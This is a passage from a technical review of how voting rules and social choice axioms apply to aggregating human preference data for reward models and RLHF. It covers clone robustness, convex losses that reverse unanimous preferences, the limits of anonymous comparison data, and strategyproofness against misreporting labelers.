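Developers can also build in the Condorcet criterion. Li and colleagues suggest allowing the network to elect only members of the top cycle, which consists of the Condorcet winner alone if there is one. This guarantees the criterion but brings back the problem of hard rules, because the set of permitted winners changes abruptly when a majority flips. For *monotonicity*, the condition that extra support should never hurt an alternative, they propose only a loss, which adds up every negative derivative of an alternative's winning probability with respect to a voter's score for it. Even an exact maximal lottery can incur this loss, because maximal lotteries violate monotonicity.

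A short argument proves that a fixed layer is Pareto optimal for every profile and every number of voters, but developers usually have to test a learned rule by sampling. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested each axiom on 400 profiles. If a rule satisfies an axiom on all 400, its true violation rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, but only for profiles drawn from the same distribution. At that rate, a million prompts could still include 7,500 violations. An and Du list certification beyond such tests as an open problem.

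Small panels are an exception. If voters' identities don't matter, five voters can rank four responses in only 98,280 ways, so a developer can check an anonymous network on all of them, which amounts to a proof. With 50 voters there are more than 10^18 ways, too many to check. Checking every case is also impossible if the network takes continuous scores, since there are infinitely many of those.

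### What an auditor can read off

An auditor can recalculate the result of a fixed Copeland layer by hand and say which contests decided it, but a learned rule has no comparable explanation. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an eight-voter profile where Borda, Copeland and Stable Voting all elect b, but their network elects a. The network's outputs were 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b, on either side of the threshold. They observe that three voters rank a first and two rank it second, which makes the choice plausible but doesn't explain how the network arrived at it. An and Du describe methods that fit a small decision tree to a voting rule's results. The tree is readable, but it only approximates the rule and may be wrong in the close cases that people are most likely to dispute.

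The best argument for accepting this opacity is speed on rules that are hard to compute. A network that imitates Kemeny's rule finds a winner in one forward pass and the gradient in one backward pass, whereas the noisy Kemeny layer needed about 900 solver runs to estimate a single derivative well. But this advantage matters only for long lists, where exact winners for training or checking the network are slow to compute and the fast approximations with guarantees are a serious alternative.

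The other argument is that learning can find compromises that no named rule offers, and these don't have to be opaque. Caiata and colleagues also searched for the points for each position that minimise axiom violations, starting from Borda's. For a single winner among seven alternatives, the violation rate fell from 1.0% to 0.8%. A developer can publish the resulting seven numbers and put them directly into the positional formula of a fixed voting layer.

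## What the comparison data allow

A developer can apply a voting rule only if the data contain the information it needs, but many preference datasets were collected with one rule in mind, or none.

| Rule | What the data must show |
|---|---|
| Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, maximin, maximal lotteries | the share of voters who prefer a to b, for every pair |
| Plurality | each voter's first choice among all the alternatives |
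| Instant runoff | first choices again after each elimination, which full rankings supply |
| Highest average value | how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another |

Pooled, anonymous comparisons are enough for the first row but not for the others. Consider two groups of five voters:

- in the first, one voter ranks A, B, C; two rank B, A, C; and two rank C, A, B;
- in the second, two rank A, B, C; and one each ranks B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A.

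In both groups, three of the five prefer A to B, three prefer A to C, and three prefer B to C. Instant runoff eliminates A in the first group and elects B, but eliminates B in the second group and elects A. No loss on pooled pairwise labels can implement instant runoff, because the two groups have identical labels but different instant-runoff winners.

The missing information can be collected without identifying annotators. If they also picked the best of all three responses, A would get one vote in the first group and two in the second, which would distinguish the groups. Another option is to record who made each comparison and fit a model to each person, as Freedman does. Each model can then rank any set of responses, so every rule in the first three rows becomes available, but the results depend on the models' accuracy.

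Strength of preference is harder to recover. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs pairs of populations that produce the same comparisons. For example, suppose everyone in the first population values b above a by 0.69, while in the second, half the people value b above a by 6.9 and the other half value a above b by 0.69. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, both populations pick b two thirds of the time, but b's average lead is 0.69 in the first and 3.1 in the second. Increasing the 6.9 would raise the second average without limit but hardly change how often that population picks b.

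### Divided, undecided or indifferent

An even split between two responses can arise in at least three ways. Annotators may form two camps with settled, opposite views, each may waver and answer differently on different days, or none may care and all pick at random because they have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. The same is true of uneven splits. If 60% choose C over A, it may be that 20% prefer C, nobody prefers A, and the other 80% choose at random.

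Borda, Copeland and the other pairwise rules treat all these populations alike. But a developer might reasonably respond to them differently, by offering the two camps different answers, collecting more labels from people who waver, and ignoring the pair if nobody cares.

Asking each annotator the same question twice distinguishes settled disagreement from wavering and indifference. If 60% of annotators always choose C and 40% always choose A, two different annotators disagree 48% of the time, and an annotator never disagrees with themselves. If everyone instead chooses C with probability 0.6, both rates are 48%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates is half the variance, across people, of their average answer, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. Wavering and indifference both give a gap of zero, so telling them apart requires an option to abstain. The method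 assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's views, but an annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it.

Repeating comparisons does not fully reveal how strong preferences are. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that, for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can give identical data but rank a pair of responses in opposite orders by average value. If preferences are bounded, the difference in average value that can go undetected shrinks as the number of repeats grows.

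### What a second comparison or a third response adds

A second comparison can be more informative if it is about something else. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a vector of features and each voter by a vector of weights on those features. The voter's value for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and all voters' weight vectors have the same magnitude.

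Suppose half the voters want long answers and half want short ones, with equal intensity, and nobody cares about anything else. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if the voters were divided over humour instead. With one comparison per voter, the data therefore don't show what people disagree about. A second comparison from each voter reveals this, because a voter in the first population who picks the longer response once will pick the longer one again.

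Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter determine the full distribution of voters' weights. One graded comparison per voter, which records whether a preference is stronger than a set threshold, is also enough for almost any threshold. A developer could then take account of inequality as well as the average. For example, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first has higher *Nash welfare*, the product of people's values.

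One comparison per voter is enough to determine the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average value. If the comparisons point equally often in every direction, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, averaged over all comparisons, equal a multiple of the average voter's weights.

This result is compatible with the example of Procaccia and colleagues because Ge and colleagues assume more. They assume that all voters' weight vectors have the same length, so no voter can care more than others about everything, and a voter who is nearly indifferent about one feature must care about another. They also assume that the developer can generate a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for real annotators and text, so the result supports collecting second comparisons more than it supports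 relying on single ones.

Asking annotators to choose among three responses instead of two reveals which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose two responses are paraphrases, a third is different, and annotators split evenly on every pair. When they choose the best of three, the different response wins half the time, because the paraphrases share their supporters. If the three responses appealed to people independently, each would win a third of the time, but the pairwise data would be the same. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if people's values follow a joint normal distribution, best-of-three choices determine its means and correlations, up to shifts and rescaling that affect no choice, whereas pairwise choices never do.

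### The choice of pairs is part of the rule

The theorem that the logistic loss implements Borda's rule assumed that annotators compare all pairs equally often. If they compare a and b n(a,b) times, the condition at the minimum becomes

Σ_b n(a,b) · [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − η(a,b)] = 0.

The model now matches each response's total wins over the comparisons that annotators happened to make. For the five voters of the running example, A wins if all pairs are equally common. But if annotators compare A with C more than twice as often as they compare either with B, C wins, even though no voter's preferences have changed. At exactly twice, A and C tie, with scores 1.39 above B's.

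The Kemeny loss has the same sensitivity when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, where A leads B by 0.1, B leads C by 0.2 and C leads A by 0.3, Kemeny's ranking is B, C, A. If annotators compare A with B four times as often as the other pairs, A's lead over B counts as 0.4 in the loss, and the best ranking becomes C, A, B.

When every pair has some data, this is easy to correct by dividing each record's loss by the number of times annotators compared that pair. A rule that works from estimated preference shares, such as a maximal lottery, needs no correction. Neither approach helps with pairs that nobody compared, which are most of the pairs in language-model training. Developers usually sample responses from a model, so an answer the model gives often will appear among the candidates many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues accordingly define a response's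 Borda score as its chance of beating a random draw from the distribution that generated the candidates.

### Near-copies change the winner

This example simplifies one from Procaccia and colleagues. Four voters rank A, B, C; three rank C, A, B; and three rank B, C, A. A has 11 Borda points, B has 10 and C has 9. A fourth option, C′, then joins the ballot. It is a light rewording of C that every voter ranks next to C, with five voters preferring each version. B beats C by seven votes to three, so it gets seven more points from C′. A loses to C by four to six, so it gets only four more. B now wins with 17 points to A's 15.

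The copy of C did nothing for C, which still trails. It helped B, the response that does best against C.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response a weight w(a) according to how distinct it is, and fits the scores by minimising

−Σ w(a) · w(b) · η(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(a) · r(a)².

The first sum runs over ordered pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the scores finite. Each response is represented as a point in a space, typically by the numerical *embedding* that a language model computes from its text. Its weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the ballot. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the response it resembles.

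The fitted scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which a response earns w(b) points for beating response b. In the table, A and B each have a third of the weight, and the two versions of C share the remaining third. The figures are each response's win rate against a random response from the ballot, where a response compared with itself counts as half a win.

| Response | Without C′ | With C′, equal weights | With C′, distinctness weights |
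|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| B | 50.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| C | 46.7% | 47.5% | 46.7% |

For any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two near-copies scores within δ of each other. This guarantee requires accurate preference shares for every pair and assumes that no annotator's value changes abruptly between neighbouring points. Inserting the word "not" into a response could break that assumption if the embedding barely moves.

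Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which they also used to simulate three kinds of annotators with different preferences for food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the scores hardly changed. This confirms that the problem can also occur in a neural network, but they designed the case to show it and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

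The weights replace an accidental choice with a deliberate one. This is an improvement, but the weights are not neutral, because they depend on the embedding, the distance and the boundaries of the space. A bizarre response far from all the others may get a large weight, and beating it will then count for a lot. In the Paris experiment, the space was a high-dimensional cube, where a random point is unlikely to resemble any real description. Other choices of space gave similar results there, but a developer would have to check this for each application.

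### Would the weights work for Kemeny and Copeland?

Kemeny's rule also needs a correction for near-copies. With the ten voters above, it ranks A first. After two copies of C join the ballot, it ranks B first, because each copy adds another six-to-four majority against A. Ranking A first would then override three such majorities, with margins totalling six votes. Ranking B first and A last overrides only A's four-vote margin over B. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie without copies, and a single copy of C makes B the winner. If the copies are exact, weighting restores the original results under both rules. For Kemeny's rule, each pair's contribution is multiplied by w(a) · w(b). For Copeland's, each win and loss is multiplied by the opponent's weight.

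Nobody appears to have shown that this works for near-copies under either rule. Procaccia and colleagues' proof relies on the penalised logistic loss being strongly convex, so that a small change in the loss moves the minimum only a little. The smooth Kemeny loss isn't convex. It can have two distant minima of almost equal depth, and a slight change in the loss may switch which one is lower. The same is true of the smooth Copeland loss, which implements Kemeny's rule in the sharp limit.

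The guarantee fails for Copeland's rule by majority labels. If 51% of voters prefer C′ to C, the majority label records a full win for C′, however similar the two are. The weighted logistic loss then gives them clearly different scores.

Freedman avoids the problem by using instant runoff as the main rule, because adding clones doesn't change its outcome. In voting theory, alternatives are *clones* if no voter ranks anything else between them, so they need not be identical. Near-copies stop being clones as soon as one voter ranks another response between them, so this protection no longer applies. Instant runoff also needs rankings, which again raises the question of who made each comparison.

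### Who made each comparison

According to Ge and colleagues, developers typically collect preference data without keeping annotator identifiers. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, for example, list a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt. HelpSteer2 has several annotators per pair, which allows majority labels and some estimate of how divided people are. CoVal's participants ranked four responses to each prompt, so a developer can apply plurality or instant runoff directly. Halpern and colleagues cite PRISM, a 2024 dataset of individualised feedback.

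Without identifiers, a developer can't fit a model to each voter, so a forward voting layer is possible only if the voters are principles or known groups. The developer also can't enforce one vote per person, so someone who labels a thousand pairs has fifty times as many records in the loss as someone who labels twenty.

Anonymity also limits what can be learned with any loss. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without annotator information, no *M-estimator* can give a consistent estimate of the variance across people in how much more they value one response than another. An M-estimator chooses parameters by minimising an average loss over the records, and all the voting losses discussed so far are used this way.

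Identifiers also make it possible to check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators in two datasets reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. A change that large could matter more than the choice between Borda and Copeland. But filtering also determines whose votes count, and people may be inconsistent because a question is hard or because they interpret its wording in different ways. The filter should therefore be examined as carefully as the voting rule.

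### Annotators who misreport

Labelers who know how the data will be used may misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse an existing method that fits a reward function to each labeler and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. In their example, a single labeler who disagrees with all the others can reduce the average value of the resulting policy almost to zero by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

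Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a training method makes honesty every labeler's best strategy, then with k labelers it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof turns the method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only rules that follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

The compromise is to take the median of the labelers' fitted weights on each feature. Someone whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. If there is enough data from each labeler and the available policies can combine feature values freely within fixed ranges, labelers gain little by lying, and the policy approaches the best average as the number of labelers and the data from each grow. The method fits a separate model to each labeler, so it can't be applied afterwards to a dataset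 that doesn't identify who gave each label.

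## When the reward model cannot express the chosen ranking

Suppose a reward model scores each response by multiplying a single feature by a fitted weight. For the five voters' alternatives, let the feature be 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A positive weight ranks them C, B, A, and a negative weight ranks them A, B, C. No weight produces any of the other four rankings, which include Kemeny's C, A, B and Borda's A, C, B.

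The model can express only two rankings. The ranking A, B, C has six disagreements with the voters, and the ranking C, B, A has nine. Kemeny's rule, restricted to these two, therefore chooses the first, which puts the Condorcet winner, C, last. The logistic loss gives the same order.

Most of the theorems so far assumed that each alternative's score can move freely, or that the model can express the target ranking. These assumptions are usually harmless for a single prompt. Nasipuri and colleagues note that with d features in general position, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses. But the model must use the same weights to score the responses to every prompt. A linear reward on a frozen network has one weight per feature, and in practice the responses far outnumber the features, so the model can't set every score gap independently. Developers usually train the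 rest of the network as well, which gives the model far more, but still finite, freedom.

### Convex losses can overrule everybody

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* introduced *linear social choice* to study this problem. Each response is represented by a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each voter ranks responses by their own weighted sum of the same features, so the model can express any individual voter's ranking. Pairwise majority consistency applies only if the model can also express the majority ranking.

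The paper proves that minimising the usual losses can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even under these favourable assumptions. The theorem applies to any loss that is lower for some correct answer than for a tie, and that is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing as the error grows. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions.

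The published counterexample has six responses, and Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four are enough. In the version below, two voters each weight the two features by 1 and 2, and a third weights them by −1 and 0. The last column comes from minimising the logistic loss numerically.

| Response | Features | Value to voters 1 and 2 | Value to voter 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
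| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three voters prefer R′ to R, but the fitted model ranks R higher. It also does not produce the majority ranking P, Q, R′, R, although it could with the first two voters' weights.

R and R′ are so similar that reversing their order hardly changes the loss. The five disputed comparisons therefore determine the weights, which are about 0.33 and 0.21. These weights happen to favour R, because R′ has less of the first feature. If R′ is ten times further from R, at (−0.1, 0.1), their comparison affects the loss enough to change the weights, and R′ ranks above R.

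The mistake has little effect here. At the policy stage with β = 10, R's lead changes the odds by about 1%. The theorem shows that training can reverse a unanimous preference, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much it matters.

### Majority labels and a rule that works

When scores were unconstrained, majority labels gave Copeland's rule, which satisfies Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this guarantee fails with linear rewards, where every rule that depends only on which alternative wins each majority contest can reverse a unanimous preference.

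The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. The ninth has all four features equal to 0.2, so its score is a fifth of the sum of the weights. That is always less than the largest absolute weight, which is the score of one of the other eight responses. The ninth response can therefore never come first, although it beats each of the others in a majority vote.

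For any response that the rule ranks above the ninth, there is a group of five voters with the same majorities who all prefer the ninth. A rule that uses only the majorities cannot exclude this group.

The paper's solution, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can place there while keeping the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. A linear program checks each candidate by searching for weights that score the required winner of each pair at least one point above the loser. With m responses, the method needs at most about m² linear programs.

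This rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and it elects any response that more than half the voters rank first. The winner still wins if a voter moves it up. However, the method assumes that the model can express each voter's ranking. If the model cannot, there may be no weights that satisfy all the unanimous preferences, in which case the method returns nothing.

It also searches over rankings, so it provides no gradient for training the features. A developer who needs a gradient could add a penalty to an ordinary loss for ranking a pair against a unanimous preference, much like the axiom losses for learned voting rules.

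### A single voter is enough

The failure can occur even when voters don't disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with one voter and three responses, in which the only obstacle is a limit on the size of the weights. For example, X could have features (1, 0), Y (0, 0) and Z (−0.01, 0.01). If the voter's weights are 0.5 and 1, X is worth 0.5, Z is worth 0.005 and Y is worth 0, so the voter ranks them X, Z, Y.

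If the model's weight vector must have length 1, pointing it in the voter's own direction gives the correct ranking, with a logistic loss of 1.68. Pointing it along the first feature lowers the loss to 1.32, because this doubles X's lead over both other responses, but it also gives Z a score of −0.01, below Y. The weights that minimize the loss are very close to these, so the model reverses one of the three pairwise preferences of its only voter.

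Without the limit on the size of the weights, the developer could scale up the voter's own weights, which would keep the responses in the correct order and bring the loss close to zero. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget. Comparisons between very different responses, or along directions that are common in the data, most influence how training allocates it. In practice, weight decay and early stopping impose such a limit. When voters disagree, a convex loss does too, because large weights produce a large loss on the comparisons where a voter disagrees with the model.

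### Bigger models and better data

A more flexible model would handle these examples, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that it fails on others. For polynomial rewards of degree k, k(k + 1) + 2 responses with two features and three voters are enough to violate both conditions. That is four responses for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, using a number of responses that grows with the cube of the width.

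Both proofs place the disputed responses so that a simple function gives them the best possible scores. They use enough of these responses that every other optimal function in the class must behave the same way near one of them. A near-copy placed there is then ranked incorrectly, as R′ was.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed architecture. Even if it does, it concerns data constructed to make a given model fail, and a large enough model can still set all the scores freely for a given dataset. Experiments are needed to measure how often training reverses unanimous preferences in ordinary data.

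Their positive result assumes that the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and cover all directions uniformly. A linear voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of this difference. If at least two voters also have different directions, a broad class of convex losses satisfies Pareto optimality for linear rewards on every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared.

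With such symmetrical data, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the model's weight vector and the angle between that vector and the voter's own. A smaller angle lowers the loss. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, rotating its weight vector towards that preference would reduce the angle to every voter's vector, so the original weights could not have been optimal.

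A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this gives the comparison of R and R′ as much influence as the others, and R′ ranks above R. But neither equal lengths nor uniform directions alone provide a general guarantee, and real responses can hardly cover thousands of dimensions uniformly. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting more data in neglected directions, but leave open how much data this would take.

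Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with uniform data, and it may also be undesirable here. If 51% of voters have one set of weights and 49% have another, the condition requires the model to adopt the larger group's weights entirely, and to switch completely if two percent of the voters change sides. Many developers would prefer weights somewhere between those of the two groups.

### Paying for the axioms with slack

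Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that the model can express anyone's ranking. They add a separate correction, or *slack*, to each response's linear score. A linear program then finds the slacks and the weights, each between −1 and 1, that minimize total slack while ensuring that every unanimous and every majority preference holds by at least a margin η.

If the majorities form a cycle, the method first orders the responses by their number of defeats and drops the majorities that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference. The corrected scores satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and they put any Condorcet winner first.

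For the five voters, with A, B and C on a line as above, the optimal solution uses a weight of η/2 and lowers B by 1.5η. The corrected scores are η for C, 0 for A and −η for B, which gives Kemeny's ranking. A new response has no correction, so only the linear part is usable after training. That part ranks the responses C, B, A, although all five voters prefer A to B.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program, which also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the margin. On this line, the program returns the same weight however strong the penalty. It counts all majorities equally, as Slater's rule does, so it favours C, B, A, which contradicts one majority, over A, B, C, which contradicts two. Leximax Copeland would return A, B, C because it cannot reverse a unanimous preference.

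For m responses, the total slack in the basic program is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, and some datasets require at least half of that. For four responses the limit is 4η, which is the total slack when all weights are zero and corrections alone produce the ranking. With the penalty, η in this bound becomes η + Δ√d, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two compared responses.

They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a political question. Each run used 500 questions and 768 features. The table shows how many preferences the linear part reversed when used without corrections.

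| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Linear program with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry model | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, violations fell by 92%. The total slack was about 0.002. Corrections alone would have required up to 4η of slack per question, or 0.02 in total at their η of 0.00001, so the linear part accounts for most of the fit to the chosen ranking.

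The comparison favours the linear programs in two ways. It counts violations on the same questions used to fit the methods, so it doesn't show which method ranks new statements better. The programs also target majority preferences, whereas the logistic loss follows Borda's rule and would contradict some majorities even with unrestricted scores. The unanimous column is more informative because Borda's rule never reverses a unanimous preference. The 2.24% in that column suggests that a restricted model does cause such reversals on real text, though at a modest rate.

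### Richer features expose more conflict

Another option is to give the model better features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a reward model's excess loss over a predictor that knows the exact preference shares into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from responses that the features can't tell apart. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences, such as cycles, that no single score per response can reproduce.

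The paper illustrates this with three responses in a cycle, where each majority is two thirds. Their features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. One of them beats the second response and the other loses to it, so on average every contest looks like a tie, which the model can easily reproduce. The whole excess loss, about 0.057 per pair, is therefore embedding loss. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but their majorities still form a cycle, so the same 0.057 is agreement cost.

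In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, and the paper concludes that richer features can make a reward model worse. Richer features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a model that has them can always reproduce the scores of a model with coarser ones, so the intermediate minimum presumably comes from how the rewards were fitted.

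The reward model's features affect who wins. If they don't distinguish A from B in the running example, the model has to give both the same score, and the logistic loss then puts C ahead of them by 0.41. If the features do distinguish A from B, A wins with the same loss and the same votes. A developer who upgrades the underlying language model may therefore change the winner without changing the voting rule.

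### What remains of the Kemeny and Copeland losses

The smooth Kemeny and Copeland losses level off for large errors, so they aren't convex and the theorem about convex losses doesn't cover them, but that alone doesn't make them safe. In the sharp limit, both are minimized by the expressible ranking with the fewest disagreements, as the consistency theorem of An and colleagues states for the Kemeny loss.

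*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies this target for linear rewards under the name *linear Kemeny*. Linear Kemeny satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because a majority ranking has fewer disagreements than any other ranking, whether or not the reward model can express the other ranking. For the four responses above, on which the logistic loss failed, it returns P, Q, R′, R. It also keeps the consistency property, which Copeland's rule lacks.

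But it violates Pareto optimality, and the paper's example is more serious than a reversed near-copy. Six voters rank twenty responses with seven features. All six give feature 1 more weight than feature 2. Five of the six give feature 2 more weight than feature 3, five of the six give feature 3 more weight than feature 4, and so on up to feature 7. Five of the six also give feature 7 more weight than feature 1. No single set of weights can satisfy all seven conditions, so the model has to break one.

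The unanimous condition determines the order of only two responses, so breaking it adds six disagreements, one per voter. Each of the other conditions determines the order of three responses, which form three pairs. Breaking one of those conditions adds twelve disagreements, raising the number on its pairs from three to fifteen. Linear Kemeny therefore breaks the unanimous condition and ranks response 2 above response 1, even though response 1 is every voter's first choice.

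This could not happen with free scores, because Kemeny's rule satisfies Pareto optimality and would put response 1 first. Adding Pareto optimality as a constraint prevents the reversal, but the rule then loses its consistency property.

At ordinary temperatures, even pairwise majority consistency may fail. With one voter and a weight vector of length 1, as in the example of X, Y and Z, minimizing the smooth Kemeny loss at τ = 1 also wrongly puts Y above Z. At τ = 0.1, the resulting weights are about 0.61 and 0.79, and they rank all three correctly. The temperature therefore has to suit the smallest difference that matters to the voters, not just the typical one.

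Uniform data would help here as well. Hollender and Kraiczy's geometric argument requires a wrong answer to have a higher loss than the corresponding right one, but it needs convexity only to show that an optimum exists. It therefore extends to the smooth Kemeny loss if the weight vector has a fixed length, and to the smooth Copeland loss, whose penalty already keeps the weights finite. Neither paper contains this conclusion.

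Nobody appears to have proved a comparable result about the Kemeny and Copeland losses for neural networks. The results on polynomials and hidden layers assume strictly convex losses, so they don't show whether these two losses also fail for those models.

Training may also be harder than with free scores. With free scores, raising a Condorcet winner's score alone always lowers the smooth Kemeny loss, so that score cannot get trapped in a local minimum. This guarantee no longer applies when responses share weights, because no score can be raised alone.

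## How much control an explicit rule gives

An and colleagues say their losses make aggregation "an explicit and controllable design choice". This is true only if the loss and its settings determine the voting rule, and different rules lead to different answers. Those differences must also remain after the language model is trained, and outsiders must be able to check which rule the developer used.

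### Does the setting fix the rule?

An and colleagues ran three experiments on this, all with synthetic preferences and without training a language model. Their reward model is a list of free scores, one for each of 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, so differences between losses can't come from the architecture. The preferences have one of four structures: clearly ordered utilities, nearly tied utilities, sharply separated utilities, or majority cycles. The labels are random draws from the resulting preference shares.

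The first experiment fits the logistic, smooth Copeland and smooth Kemeny losses over a grid of temperatures τ and, for the Copeland loss, also over its sharpness β and penalty λ. The plots show whether the top-scoring alternative is the Copeland winner and how far the ranking is from Kemeny's. The logistic loss stayed far from Kemeny's ranking under all four structures, while the smooth Kemeny loss came much closer. The smooth Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was erratic near ties. The logistic loss missed the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tie cases.

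That last result is odd. If preference shares rise with the gap in utility, as they do in the usual models, an alternative with higher utility does better against every opponent. The Borda, majority and Kemeny rankings are then the same, so at its population optimum the logistic loss should make no errors in three of the four structures. Its large errors there must come from sampling, the optimiser or the way An and colleagues generated the shares. The paper names the structures but gives no formulas for them, so the code repository it links to is the place to look for an explanation. Until the errors are explained, the plots are poor evidence about voting rules.

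The second experiment is more convincing. Each comparison comes from a randomly drawn hidden context with its own utilities, and An and colleagues vary how common each context is. The logistic loss often failed to elect the Condorcet winner. The smooth Kemeny loss always elected it, and the smooth Copeland loss did so when its majorities were stable. This is what the theory predicts. But Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both elect a Condorcet winner, so the experiment can't show that the two new losses differ, and in the sharp limit they don't differ.

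The third experiment plots the average size of the gradient against the score gap after training. An and colleagues report that the logistic loss's gradients are concentrated around a gap of zero, and they use the shapes of the curves to explain why the losses behave differently. But the losses differ mainly in how they treat records that the model gets badly wrong, and few of those remain once training has converged, so a plot made after training can hide the difference. Suppose the fitted model correctly predicts that a share p of voters prefers a. The logistic gradient then has size (1 − p)/τ on a fraction p of the records and p/τ on the rest, which averages 2p(1 − p)/τ. The Kemeny gradient has size p(1 − p)/τ on every record, so the two curves have the same shape.

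Settings can also determine which axioms hold. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback satisfies monotonicity on all profiles of complete rankings exactly when the penalty for leaving the starting model is at least 1/8. For arbitrary preferences, the bound is 3/8. Munos and colleagues reported their results with a penalty of 0.008. On one CoVal prompt, with a penalty of 0.01 and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, moving a response up in a single voter's ranking lowers its probability from 59% to 45%. DPO satisfies monotonicity at every setting.

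### Does another rule give another answer?

Freedman's pipeline avoids these uncertainties by applying a hard rule to explicit ballots. The language model generates several answers, a jury of personalised reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one to show. Only the rankings count, so a reward model whose scores are ten times larger has no more influence than the others.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each juror has a weight for each of six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity. The weights are drawn from distributions that Freedman set by hand for each century. Juries of 30 voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. For each question and type of jury, Freedman drew 200 random juries and recorded the most frequent winner under each of four rules.

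All four rules produced the same winner in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. The table shows the other four cases, with the share of the 200 juries that elected each answer.

| Question and jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality, mixed | no. 6 (55%) | no. 6 (67%) | no. 8 (66%) | no. 8 (66%) |
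| Marriage, 21st century | no. 9 (89%) | no. 9 (64%) | no. 9 (51%) | no. 1 (94%) |
| Marriage, mixed | no. 4 (47%) | no. 4 (41%) | no. 6 (80%) | no. 6 (70%) |
| Witchcraft, 21st century | no. 9 (97%) | no. 9 (81%) | no. 4 (59%) | no. 4 (98%) |

In three of the four cases where the rules disagree, the rules that count first places pick a different winner from the rules that count pairwise wins. No loss on pooled pairwise labels can switch between these two kinds of rule. A developer can switch between Borda and Copeland by using majority labels, but those two rules differ in only one case out of twelve, and in that case Copeland's winner came first in barely half the juries.

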